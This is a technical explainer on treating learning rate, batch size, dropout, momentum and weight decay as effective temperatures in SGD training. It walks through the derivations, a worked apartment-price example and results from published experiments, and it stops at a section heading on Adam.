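# Learning rate and dropout as effective temperatures in neural network training

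## What it means to give training a temperature

An effective temperature measures how strongly randomness shakes a neural network's parameters during training. The term comes from statistical physics, where a liquid's temperature determines how hard its molecules jostle anything floating in it. Training is random because each step uses only a small sample of the data, and because some methods, of which dropout is the best known, add randomness on purpose. Practitioners control the amount of randomness mainly through the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters), the batch size (how many examples each step uses) and the dropout rate (what share of the network each step switches off). Physicists and machine-learning researchers have tried to combine these settings into one temperature and use it to explain why noisy training often finds networks that work well on new data.

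### The parts of a training run

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large networks have billions of them, but one is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. For example, a model of apartment prices might have a single parameter w and predict w hundred thousand euros for every apartment. Its training data are a thousand sales, half at 200,000 euros and half at 400,000.

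The training loss measures how badly the predictions miss at a given parameter value, averaged over the training data. If we measure each miss by half the squared error, the loss is 0.5 at w = 3 and 2.5 at w = 5. Plotted over all values of w, the loss forms a bowl with its bottom at 3. Researchers call this surface the loss landscape. Its lowest point is a minimum, meaning that every small move away from it raises the loss. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe real landscapes as having a vast number of local minima, plateaus, and saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

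The gradient is the slope of the loss in each parameter. In the example it equals w − 3, so at w = 5 it is 2, and raising w by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, and the learning rate η multiplies the step: with η = 0.1 the parameter goes from 5 to 4.8. On a large data set the full gradient costs too much to compute at every step, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a random batch of B examples:

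θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · (gradient of the loss on the batch at θ(t)),

where θ stands for all the parameters together. One pass through the whole data set is an epoch.

With a batch of one, the gradient estimate at w = 5 is either 3 (a cheap apartment) or 1 (an expensive one). These average to the full gradient of 2, but each is off by 1, and that error is the gradient noise. At the minimum the full gradient is zero, yet a single example still pushes w up or down with a force of 1, so w never comes to rest. At η = 0.1, its typical distance from the minimum is 0.23. Cutting η to 0.01 reduces that distance to 0.07, while keeping η at 0.1 and averaging over four examples reduces it to 0.11.

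How much the wandering raises the loss depends on the curvature h, the second derivative of the loss, which measures how quickly the slope changes. The price example has a curvature of 1, and a displacement of 0.1 from the bottom adds 0.005 to the loss. With a curvature of 100, the same displacement would add 0.5. A minimum with high curvature is called sharp, and one with low curvature is called flat. A network with many parameters has a different curvature in each direction, and the Hessian matrix contains all the second derivatives. Huang and Deng (2026), in their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, report that trained networks usually have high curvature in a few directions and are nearly flat in most.

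Dropout adds randomness inside the network. At each training step, it sets the output of each unit (a small computing element that takes in numbers and passes one on) to zero with probability q, the dropout rate. It multiplies the remaining outputs by 1/(1−q) to keep the average output the same. In a layer of 100 units with q = 0.2, each step zeroes the outputs of a new random set of about 20 units and multiplies the rest by 1.25. After training, all the units are normally active.

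None of this guarantees a useful network, because a network can fit its training data and still fail on other data. Held-out performance is the loss or accuracy on data not used in training. For the price model, this is data on a few hundred apartments sold the following month. Lavie and colleagues call success on held-out data generalisation, meaning accurate prediction on new data from the same source as the training data.

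### Hot and cold particles

Physicists' standard picture of motion under a steady pull and random kicks is a grain of dust in a thick liquid, moving over a landscape of valleys in which height represents energy. The slope pulls the grain downhill while the liquid's molecules strike it from all sides, and the liquid is thick enough that the grain never coasts. Temperature sets the strength of the kicks. At zero temperature, the grain slides to the floor of the nearest valley and stops. Slightly above zero, it jitters there. At higher temperatures, a chance run of kicks occasionally carries it over a ridge into the next valley, and at very high temperatures the ridges barely confine it.

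Given enough time, the probability distribution of the grain's position stops changing and is called the stationary distribution. For this idealised grain, the probability of finding it at a point is proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is the energy at that point and T is the temperature in the same units. Suppose two valleys have the same shape, but one is deeper by 1 unit of energy. The grain spends about 1.6 times as long in the deeper valley as in the other at T = 2, and about 150 times as long at T = 0.2.

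So, given enough time, a cold grain would spend a much larger share of it in deep valleys, but it may never reach one. The time to escape from a valley grows roughly as exp(barrier/T). For a barrier of 2, the exponential factor is under 3 at the higher temperature and about 22,000 at the lower. Metalworkers handle the same conflict by annealing, in which they heat the solid until its particles move freely and then cool it slowly. Simulated annealing applies this method to optimisation problems, and TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna, credits it to Kirkpatrick in 1983 and Cerny in 1984.

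The width of a valley matters as well as its depth. The formula exp(−E/T) gives a probability to each point, and a wide valley has more points near its floor, so the grain spends more time in the wider of two equally deep valleys. This is an effect of entropy, and it is why flat minima are relevant here.

### The analogy and its practical claim

In training, the grain's position corresponds to the parameters, its energy to the training loss, and the molecular kicks to gradient noise. For small learning rates, Huang and Deng write SGD as an equation of the same form as the grain's, with a steady drift down the gradient of the full loss and a random term whose strength depends on the ratio η/B. That ratio is the temperature, up to a constant. In the price model, the parameter strayed by 0.23 with η = 0.1 and B = 1. With η = 0.4 and B = 4, which gives the same ratio, it strays by 0.25, and the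 small difference comes from the larger step size.

In practice, this means that learning rate, batch size and dropout rate are partly interchangeable ways of setting the temperature. If a training job moves to more machines and the batch size quadruples, quadrupling the learning rate keeps the temperature the same. Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch towards the end of a run cools it. Dropout also affects the temperature, because switching units off at random makes the gradient vary from step to step, even on an unchanged batch. It fits this description least well of the three because it also shifts the average gradient, which amounts to adding a penalty to the loss.

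Experiments give the claim some support. *Stochastic gradient descent with random learning rate* (2020) includes pairs of training runs with different settings but the same computed temperature. In one pair, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits with batches of 60 and a momentum of 0.75, then with batches of 30 and a momentum of 0.5. Momentum is the share of the previous step that carries over into the next, and a momentum of m multiplies the temperature by 1/(1−m). The two runs therefore have the same temperature, because 60 × 0.25 and 30 × 0.5 both equal 15. The paper treats such runs as equivalent in practice, but warns that temperature is strictly a property of systems in equilibrium, and that equilibrium in training is "a delicate assumption, to say the least".

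The analogy holds only partly, even without dropout. *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) measures temperature from the motion of the parameters instead of computing it from the settings. The measured temperature rose with the learning rate and went to zero as the learning rate did, as the analogy predicts. It did not vary monotonically with batch size. The noise vanished as the batch approached the whole data set, as it must, but over part of the range a smaller batch gave a lower temperature, where the ratio η/B predicts a higher one.

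Researchers also define temperature in different ways. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) lists several definitions, including the ratio η/B, the average kinetic energy of individual parameters, and the value at which a trained network minimises its free energy, a quantity that balances low loss against a wide spread of weights. These definitions can give different numbers. Gradient noise also varies in strength with direction and position, unlike the kicks from the liquid in the physical picture, so exp(−L/T), with the training loss L in place of energy, is at best an approximate description of real training.

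### Three things called "smooth"

Researchers often say that noise smooths training. This can mean three different things, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

For a given network and data set, the training loss is a fixed surface that neither noise nor the learning rate changes. But when noise keeps the parameters moving, they respond over many steps to roughly the slope of the loss averaged over the neighbourhood they move through. This average is the smoothed loss, the mean of L(θ + ε) over random displacements ε. Smoothing nearly removes dents much narrower than the typical displacement but preserves broad valleys. In the price model at η = 0.1 and B = 1, the smoothed loss at the bottom of the bowl is about 0.526, compared with 0.5 for the loss itself, and the bowl keeps its shape.

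Flatness is low curvature of the original loss surface at the minimum where training ends up. One can measure it without knowing whether the optimiser was noisy.

The smoothness of the learned function concerns its inputs, whereas the smoothed loss and flatness both concern the network's parameters. A function is smooth in this sense if a small change in the input changes the output only slightly. For example, slightly brightening a photograph should barely change the network's prediction.

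Each step in the argument connecting these ideas needs its own evidence, and each can fail. The argument is that noise makes the optimiser follow a smoothed loss, the smoothed loss steers it to a flat minimum, a flat minimum gives a smooth function, and a smooth function does well on held-out data. Huang and Deng report that the pull of noise towards flat regions can reverse when the training labels are noisier in some directions than in others. A large learning rate can also keep curvature low without noise, so reaching a flat minimum does not prove that noise was the cause.

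The inference from flatness to a smooth function fails in a two-parameter example. Let a network output a · max(0, b·x). The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function, so they are equally smooth in x and fit any data equally well. With a squared-error loss, however, the curvature along b is a hundred times higher at the second setting. Smoothness doesn't guarantee good predictions either. The apartment model is as smooth as a function can be because it ignores its inputs, but it predicts 300,000 euros for every property.

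### Where the idea came from

The thermal interpretation of learning predates modern deep learning. In 1993 Tom Heskes and Bert Kappen published a mathematical treatment of learning from one example at a time, and with Eddy Slijpen they asked how fast to lower the learning rate so that a network ends in the best minimum rather than just a nearby one. They started with a system that has one global and one local minimum, then extended the analysis to many minima. In the long run, the best schedule sets the learning rate to a constant divided by the logarithm of time. This is extremely slow, because halving the learning rate requires squaring the number of steps.

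The idea of flat minima has a separate origin. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994) proposed searching for them in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, and gave the full account in *Flat Minima* (1997). They reasoned that a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe than a sharp one, because its weights can be specified less precisely, and that a network with a shorter description should overfit less. Their method added a penalty to the loss for sensitivity to changes in the weights, and used no noise. On a small classification task with 200 training points and an unavoidable error of 9.27 per cent, ten ordinary networks ended between 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points above that error, while ten networks with the penalty ended within 0.25 points of it.

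The two lines of research met around 2016, when Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported that training with large batches tends to reach sharper minima and perform worse on held-out data. Because batch size affects the amount of gradient noise, several thermal explanations soon followed. Mandt et al. (2017) and Jastrzębski et al. (2017) worked from the continuous-time equation for SGD. Smith and Le (2018) connected the noise level to the sharpness of the minima that training reaches. Chaudhari and Soatto (2018) showed that the stationary distribution has the training loss as its energy only if the gradient noise is equally strong in all directions.

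## How minibatch noise becomes a temperature

Under several assumptions, a short calculation turns the SGD update into the equation of motion of a grain in a liquid and yields the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B. The practical rules for setting learning rate and batch size depend on only some of these assumptions, while the formula exp(−L/T) requires all of them, so the rules can work in networks where the formula is false.

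### From one update to a differential equation

Let g_n be the gradient of the loss on training example n. The full gradient ∇L is the average of g_n over all N examples. The noise covariance C is the matrix that describes how much the single-example gradients vary around this average in each direction, and which directions vary together. In the apartment model, C is the number 1.

A batch gradient is the average of B single-example gradients, so it equals

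∇L(θ) + ξ,

where ξ is the gradient noise, with mean zero and covariance C/B. Dividing by B assumes that the B draws are independent. Training code usually violates this slightly, because it draws a batch without putting examples back. For that case Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, give a covariance of (1/B − 1/N)C. This is almost C/B when the data set is much larger than the batch, and it is zero when the batch is the whole data set.

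The calculation also assumes that ξ is Gaussian. The central limit theorem supports this, because an average of many independent terms is close to Gaussian unless a few of the terms are enormous. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, examined the gradient of one output weight in a small, freshly initialised network. The gradient's distribution had two peaks across single images, but one peak and a slight skew when averaged over batches of 30. This example covers only one weight at initialisation, and Smith and Le accept that rare, very large gradients could break the assumption. For some purposes, the noise in each update doesn't need to be Gaussian, because its sum over many small updates is close to Gaussian anyway.

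With Gaussian noise the update becomes

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η∇L(θ(k)) + (η/√B) C^½ z(k),

where z(k) is a vector of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the matrix C^½ (the square root of C) gives the noise the right size in each direction.

Now change the clock, so that each update takes a time η instead of a time 1. The gradient term is then the slope multiplied by the elapsed time. For the noise term, we need Brownian motion W, a continuous random walk whose displacement over a time η has variance η. Such a displacement equals √η · z, and since η/√B = √(η/B) · √η, the noise term is √(η/B) C^½ times a Brownian displacement. The update is therefore exactly what a computer would do to simulate the stochastic differential equation

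dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) C(θ)^½ dW

in time steps of length η.

The continuous equation can replace the discrete steps only if they are small enough that the gradient and C barely change during one update. According to Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, SGD should follow the equation when η is far below 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

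The learning rate and the batch size enter the equation only through their ratio, η/B. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that two runs with the same ratio simulate the same equation with different step lengths. Multiplying both settings by 5 makes each update cover 5 times as much time and use 5 times as many examples. The time covered per example stays the same, so the two learning curves should coincide when plotted against epochs.

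The equation differs from the physicist's in how its noise depends on the step size. In ordinary Brownian motion, the random displacement over a short time is proportional to the square root of that time, so shrinking the time step doesn't change the temperature. Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, and Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, both point out that in SGD the drift and the random part of an update are both proportional to η. If η goes to zero at a fixed batch size, the noise vanishes and only smooth descent along the gradient remains. The differential equation therefore approximates SGD at one particular learning rate, and η remains in it as the strength of the noise.

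### The Gibbs distribution

To get from the equation to a temperature, assume that the noise is equally strong in all directions and everywhere in the landscape: C = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. The equation simplifies to

dθ = −∇L dt + √(ησ²/B) dW.

Physicists write the equation for a grain in a liquid with √(2T) in front of dW. Matching the two gives

T = ησ²/(2B).

The stationary distribution follows from a balance of two flows. The slope carries probability downhill, at a rate −p∇L, where p is the probability density. The noise spreads probability from crowded places to empty ones, at a rate −T∇p. If the two flows cancel everywhere, then p∇L + T∇p = 0, which means that the slope of log p is −∇L/T. The solution is

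p(θ) ∝ exp(−L(θ)/T),

the Gibbs distribution. (*Three Factors* prints an exponent that is only a quarter of this size, which doesn't match the paper's own differential equation. The slip leaves the dependence on η/B untouched.)

In the apartment model, η = 0.1 and B = 1 give T = 0.05. The Gibbs distribution is then a bell curve centred on w = 3 with a standard deviation of 0.22, close to the exact value of 0.23.

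Training reaches a stationary distribution only under two more conditions. The loss must rise far from the origin, for example because of a penalty on large weights, or the probability keeps spreading outward and never settles. The run must also last long enough to cross the ridges between minima many times, which rarely happens at low temperature. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, therefore make a more modest claim, about the spread of the parameters around a single minimum. They divide training into three phases: a search for a minimum, about which little can be said in general; a fairly direct approach to it; and a last phase in which SGD samples from the stationary distribution around it.

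The least realistic of all these assumptions is that the noise is equally strong in every direction.

### The noise scale and the three factors

Smith and Le express the same quantity as a "noise scale", g = ε(N/B − 1), which is approximately εN/B. Here ε is the learning rate. The factor N appears because they work with the loss summed over the training set, whereas L is the average. To get from one to the other, note that the energy is then N·L and the temperature is gσ²/2. Their quotient is L divided by

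(ησ²/2)(1/B − 1/N).

This is the earlier temperature, corrected for drawing examples without replacement. The correction lowers the temperature by 0.3 per cent for 50,000 examples and batches of 128, but halves it for 1,000 examples and batches of 500. Smith and Le trained on 1,000 images with batches from 1 to 1,000, so they had to include the correction.

Temperature has a natural unit when it is measured against the summed loss. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior is the probability of each parameter setting given the data. If the loss is a negative log-probability and includes the prior, the posterior is proportional to exp(−summed loss), so a grain at T = 1 visits parameter settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Mandt and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size to bring the stationary distribution of SGD as close as possible to the posterior, then used plain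 SGD as an approximate sampler that needs little compute. Smith and Le used the noise scale to predict which batch size gives the best test accuracy.

The three factors in the title of Jastrzębski and colleagues' paper are the learning rate, the batch size and the noise covariance. Their argument concerns a minimum where the loss looks like a bowl with Hessian H. For such a bowl, Mandt and colleagues give the covariance Σ of the wandering parameters as the solution of

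ΣH + HΣ = (η/B)C.

The average excess loss, meaning the loss above the bottom of the bowl, is half the trace of HΣ (the sum of its diagonal entries). Taking the trace of both sides shows that this excess is (η/4B) times the trace of C. So for small steps, the excess depends on the noise but not on the curvature.

Jastrzębski and colleagues then assume that C equals H, which turns the excess loss into (η/4B) times the trace of H. If two runs end at the same loss, the one with the higher η/B must then be in a flatter minimum. This link to flatness depends on the assumption that C equals H, which is roughly true when the loss is a negative log-probability and the model's predictions match the distribution of the data. As Schmid and Murray note, the assumption fails for a network that fits noiseless targets perfectly, because every example's gradient is then zero, and so is C. In *How Many Factors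 Influence Minima in SGD?*, Luo and Wang (2020) numerically confirmed a four-factor version of the relations, in which the Hessian and the noise covariance enter separately, and found that the three-factor version may not hold outside its special case.

### A bowl with exact numbers

In one dimension it is possible to skip the differential equation altogether. Let L = ½hw², with curvature h and noise variance C per example. One update gives

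w(k+1) = (1 − ηh)·w(k) − ηξ(k).

If the spread of w has settled, its variance V must be the same before and after the update:

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²C/B.

Solving for V gives a stationary variance of

V = ηC / (B·h·(2 − ηh)),

and a mean excess loss, ½hV, of

ηC / (2B(2 − ηh)).

When ηh is small, 2 − ηh is close to 2, so the excess loss is approximately ηC/(4B). This equals T/2, the result from the differential equation. The table compares the exact values with this prediction for C = 1. Because η/B is the same in every row, the predicted excess loss is always 0.00078.

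| Learning rate η | Batch size B | Curvature h | Typical distance from the minimum | Exact excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.00079 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 1 | 0.041 | 0.00082 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.00087 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 10 | 0.018 | 0.0016 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 19 | 0.041 | 0.016 |

Doubling both settings at h = 1 raises the excess loss by about 6 per cent, so the two runs are similar but not identical. The excess loss is double the differential equation's prediction at h = 10 and twenty times the prediction at h = 19. At h = 20, where ηh = 2, the formula divides by zero. Each update then moves the parameter as far past the minimum as it was before, and the noise accumulates without limit. The differential equation doesn't capture this instability and still predicts an excess loss of 0.00078 at h = 20.

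Schmid and Murray derived equations for the mean and covariance of the parameters that keep this effect, and for a bowl-shaped loss these place the instability exactly at h = 2/η. To test the equations, they trained 256 copies of a tiny two-layer network to classify handwritten zeros and ones. The copies started from the same parameters but used different random batches, and Schmid and Murray measured how far they drifted apart. At low and intermediate noise, the equations predicted the total variance to within 10 per cent, over a range in which the variance grew a hundredfold. With the smallest batches the prediction was worse, and the losses had heavy tails, with a few copies far from the rest. This is good evidence that the spread can be calculated from the gradient noise and the curvature, at least over the 200 steps of the test.

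### The same excess loss in every direction

The first two rows of the table differ tenfold in curvature but hardly at all in excess loss. The parameter strays three times as far in the flatter bowl, but the same displacement raises the loss less there, and the two effects cancel. If ηh is small and the noise is equally strong in every direction, each direction of a multidimensional bowl contributes T/2 to the excess loss. Physicists call this the equipartition theorem. In thermal equilibrium, every spring in a system has the same average energy, however stiff it is.

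A loss of 0.00078 sounds negligible, but it adds up over directions. A thousand such directions contribute 0.78.

Starting from the bottom of the bowl, the excess loss in a direction with curvature h approaches its final value over roughly 1/(2ηh) updates, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, that is 5 updates for h = 1 and 5,000 for h = 0.001. The steep directions of a network therefore reach thermal equilibrium early, while the flattest may not reach it before training ends.

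In *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this difference to model how language models train. They picture the loss landscape as a river at the bottom of a steep valley. Training moves slowly along the river, where the loss gradually falls, and bounces quickly between the valley walls. The total loss is the height of the river plus a thermal loss from the bouncing. For SGD, their thermal loss per valley direction is ησ²/4, where σ² is now the variance of the batch gradient, so it agrees with the bowl formula. Because they keep the batch size fixed, they call the learning rate the temperature.

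They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Each run had 2,000 steps of rising learning rate, 7,000 steps at 0.0006, and 1,000 steps of decay to a final learning rate that they varied from run to run. If the thermal loss is proportional to temperature, the final loss should be a straight line in the final learning rate. Except at the smallest rates, it was:

validation loss = 3.145 + 110 × final learning rate.

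At the full rate of 0.0006, the second term is 0.066, or about 2 per cent of the loss. Liu and colleagues divided the slope by their estimate of the gradient noise and concluded that about 5 million directions, 4 per cent of the total, behave like valley walls.

The straight line is good evidence for the thermal picture, since the loss didn't have to be linear. The figure of 5 million is much less certain. It comes from applying the theory to the slope, with no separate count of steep directions, and it assumes the noise is the same in all of them. It also relies on a formula for a simplified optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient, whereas the model was trained with Adam.

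### Scaling the learning rate with the batch

The first practical rule is to multiply the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. *Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) argues for this without a differential equation or the central limit theorem, by comparing two updates at learning rate η/2 and batch size B with one update at learning rate η and batch size 2B. Both options use 2B examples. If the gradient barely changes between the two small updates, both options move the parameters by −η∇L on average. They also have the same variance, because the two small updates contribute (η/2)²C/B each, which adds up to η²C/(2B), the variance of the single large update.

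By this argument, the rule fails when the learning rate is too large. In the bowl with h = 1, doubling both settings four times takes them from η = 0.1 and B = 32 to η = 1.6 and B = 512. The excess loss is then 0.0039, almost five times its starting value, and one more doubling makes training diverge.

Real networks follow the same pattern. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained VGG11, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The learning curves were nearly the same with η = 0.001 and B = 128 as with η = 0.005 and B = 640. They also increased the batch size for a deeper network from 50 to 500 and tried several learning rates. Multiplying the rate by 10 matched the original curve best, ahead of the factor of √10 that other researchers had proposed.

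*Width of Minima Reached by Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), the peer-reviewed version of the work, includes the accuracies for larger factors. The baseline was η = 0.1 with B = 50. With 45,000 training images, multiplying both η and B by 9 lowered validation accuracy from 90.4 to 90.0 per cent. Multiplying them by 15 lowered it to 88.6 per cent, and at least one of the five runs diverged. With 12,000 images, the rule broke down at smaller factors. Accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points at a factor of 9 and by about 14 points at a factor of 13.

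Those experiments impose the rule and check whether the results match. Smith, Elsen and De gave more convincing evidence by searching for the best learning rate separately at every batch size. For a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size and then stopped rising. Test accuracy stayed constant up to a batch of 512 and fell beyond it. They call the first regime noise-dominated and the second curvature-dominated, because in the second the limit 2/λ sets the learning rate. Once the learning rate can't rise, a larger batch lowers the temperature.

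The rule also holds only if the gradients of the examples in a batch are independent. Batch normalisation, which many image networks use, breaks this condition because it standardises the signals inside the network using averages over the batch. Smith, Elsen and De therefore computed these averages over groups of a fixed size, whatever the batch size.

*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that, for small batches, the best learning rate grows in proportion to the batch size B with SGD but to √B with Adam.

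Networks can also fail to learn when η/B is too high. Park and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers at many combinations of η/B and initial weight size. They found one region where the networks learned well, another where large initial weights jammed them, and a third where the fluctuations were too strong for learning.

### Decay as cooling

Training runs usually end with a falling learning rate. In the thermal picture, this helps because it lowers T, and the excess loss is proportional to T. Smith, Elsen and De suggest treating a learning rate schedule in the noise-dominated regime as a sequence of temperatures, each held for a certain number of epochs.

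In the bowl with h = 1, η = 0.1 and B = 32, the excess loss is 0.00082. We can lower the temperature tenfold by reducing η to 0.01, which eventually brings the excess loss down to 0.000079, or by raising B to 320, which brings it to 0.000082. With the lower learning rate, the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 50 updates, which use 1,600 examples. With the larger batch, this takes about 5 updates, which use roughly 1,500 examples. The amount of computing is almost the same, but the larger batch needs a tenth of the updates, and with enough processors each update takes no longer than before.

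Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, found that increasing the batch size instead of lowering the learning rate usually gives the same learning curves on both training and test data. They used this method to train ResNet-50, a standard image network, to 76.1 per cent validation accuracy on the ImageNet photographs in under 30 minutes. The swap also works for raising the temperature. Jastrzębski and colleagues compared a learning rate that jumped up and down during training with a batch size that did the same. Test accuracy was 90.23 per cent with the varying learning rate and 90.24 with the varying batch size, against 88.17 with both held constant.

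Meterez and colleagues proved a version of the equivalence for SGD on linear regression with noisy targets. They compared a run that doubles its batch size after each phase with one that halves its learning rate, where both see the same amount of data per phase. The expected error of the first run is within a constant factor of the second's. The two errors could still differ noticeably, and the loss in linear regression has only one valley, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that two such runs of a neural network would end in the same place.

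They also calculated how much time the swap can save. A common schedule lowers the learning rate along a quarter of a cosine wave, so its average over the run is 2/π, or 64 per cent, of the starting value. Holding the learning rate fixed and growing the batch to match would take 36 per cent fewer updates. They saved about that much on language models with 150 to 600 million parameters, using a variant for Adam that lowers the learning rate by only the square root of the usual factor and grows the batch to make up the rest. The largest model ended at a validation loss of 2.7132 with the growing batch and 2.7128 with the cosine schedule. When the initial batch was already very large, though, none of the batch schedules they tried could match learning-rate decay.

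Other experiments on small language models gave similar results. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and doubled the batch size after 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the data. The model did about as well as it did with two standard learning-rate decay schedules. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues derived a noise scale proportional to η/B. They predicted from it that increasing the batch size would work about as well as lowering the learning rate, and their runs matched the prediction.

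Lowering the learning rate reduces the temperature but also slows the parameters' response to it, so there is an optimal cooling speed. For a single direction of curvature h that starts in equilibrium, Liu and colleagues found that the fastest way to remove the thermal loss with SGD is to halve the learning rate at once and then decay it as 1/(1 + t/t_h), where t counts updates and t_h = 2/(ηh). For η = 0.1, t_h is 20 updates when h = 1 and 2,000 when h = 0.01, so no single schedule is ideal for a network with many curvatures. In the GPT-2 runs, the best final learning rate was about 0.00005. Runs that went lower in the same 1,000 steps ended with a higher loss, which Liu and colleagues attribute to cooling too quickly for the valley directions to stay in equilibrium.

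## Where the simple formula needs correcting and where it fails

The formula T = ησ²/(2B) describes plain SGD. Most training runs add momentum, normalisation layers, weight decay or the Adam optimiser, and each changes which combination of settings determines the temperature. A few lines of algebra can correct the formula for these additions. The formula is harder to correct when the noise is much stronger in some directions than in others, or when the batch is so large that the first few updates cover most of the distance to a solution.

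### Momentum

Momentum carries a share m of each step over into the next. Each gradient therefore moves the parameters by η times its value when it arrives, ηm times one update later, ηm² times the update after that, and so on, for a total of η/(1 − m). With m = 0.9 and η = 0.01, the total is 0.1, so the run has the same temperature as plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.1.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, use this replacement for the spread of the parameters around a minimum. Sclocchi and Wyart (2023), in *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, also found that momentum acts much like a rescaled learning rate. For the bowl-shaped loss it is possible to check the replacement exactly, because the excess loss with momentum is

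ηC(1 + m) / (2B(1 − m)(2(1 + m) − ηh)).

With C = 1, B = 32, η = 0.01 and m = 0.9, the excess loss is 0.00078 at a curvature of 1 and 0.00082 at a curvature of 19. The differential equation predicts 0.00078 for both. Plain SGD with η = 0.1 has an excess loss of 0.016 at a curvature of 19, so the formula is more accurate with momentum than without it, because each step is smaller.

Replacing η with η/(1 − m) assumes that the gradient changes little over about 1/(1 − m) updates, the time an old gradient takes to fade. Some optimisers, including Adam, multiply each new gradient by 1 − m before adding it to their running average. Each gradient's contributions then sum to η, so no correction is needed.

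### Normalisation layers and weight decay

A normalisation layer rescales the signals passing through it to a standard size. If all the weights feeding into the layer double, the layer cancels the change and the network computes the same function. The loss therefore depends only on the direction of the weight vector, not its length r.

The length r of the weight vector still affects training. Doubling it halves the gradient, because the same displacement turns the vector through half the angle. A step of a given size also turns a longer vector less. These two effects multiply, so the direction changes at a rate proportional to η/r², which researchers call the effective learning rate.

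Weight decay controls r. At each update it shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. The gradient noise does the opposite. Gradients of a loss that ignores length are always perpendicular to the weight vector, and by Pythagoras' theorem a perpendicular step makes a vector longer. Let σ² be the variance of the batch gradient in each direction for weights of length 1, and let d be the number of weights. In one update, weight decay lowers r² by 2ηλr² and noise raises it by η²σ²(d − 1)/r². The two balance when

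r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1)/(2λ).

Putting this length into the temperature, ησ²/(2r²), gives

T = √(ηλσ²/(2(d − 1))).

So the temperature depends on the product of learning rate and weight decay. Doubling η and halving λ leaves it unchanged and only makes the weight vector about 1.4 times as long. The temperature still depends on batch size, because σ² is the variance of a batch gradient and falls as 1/B.

This formula holds only once the weight length r has settled, which takes roughly 1/(4ηλ) updates. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that is 5,000 updates. If the learning rate then drops to 0.01, the temperature immediately falls tenfold because r has not yet changed. Over the next 50,000 updates or so, the weights shrink and the temperature climbs back to about a third of its original value. Many runs end before that, so in practice a late cut in the learning rate cools a normalised network more than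 the settled-state formula implies.

In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, Sadrtdinov and colleagues worked out the stationary distribution for three ways of training such a network, assuming equally strong noise in all directions:

- With a fixed radius, the optimiser rescales the weights to the same length after every update. The temperature is ησ²/(2r²), and weight decay has no role.
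- With a fixed effective rate, the optimiser raises η in proportion to r². The temperature is then half the effective rate times σ², and weight decay determines only the length of the weights.
- With a fixed learning rate, the usual practice, the length settles as described above and the temperature depends on ηλ.

In each case the probability of a direction is proportional to exp(−L/T). Sadrtdinov and colleagues noticed that the settled length r of the weight vector obeys the ideal gas law, pV = RT, if the pressure p is λ, the volume V is r²/2 and the constant R is (d − 1)/2. Weight decay presses the weights inwards like a piston, and noise pushes them out. The law holds even though a network's parameters interact strongly, unlike the particles of an ideal gas, because the interactions depend only on the direction of the weight vector and the volume depends only on its length.

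Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested this first in a simulation with three parameters and artificial noise, where the average loss, the length and the entropy (how widely the parameters spread) all matched the formulas. They then trained a slimmed-down ResNet-18, an image network, with 43,692 parameters on CIFAR-10. Each run lasted a million updates with batches of 128, at many combinations of η and λ. The length followed the predicted formula except when η and λ were both large. But the noise variance changed with ηλ, and at the strongest weight decay, raising the learning rate lowered the temperature over part of the range.

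Because the length prediction needs only the differential equation, Sadrtdinov and colleagues also tested a prediction from thermodynamics, a Maxwell relation that links how entropy responds to different settings. It predicts that entropy should grow faster with log η than with log λ, by exactly (d − 1)/2. After smoothing, the measured entropies satisfied the relation to within about 3 per cent. This is a weaker test of thermodynamics than it seems, because the relation also follows from two simpler facts, that the length grows as the fourth root of η/λ and that the spread of directions depends only on ηλ. The result is good evidence for the product rule but not for the claim that exp(−L/T) describes the network, which Sadrtdinov and colleagues didn't expect because real gradient noise isn't uniform.

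### Adam

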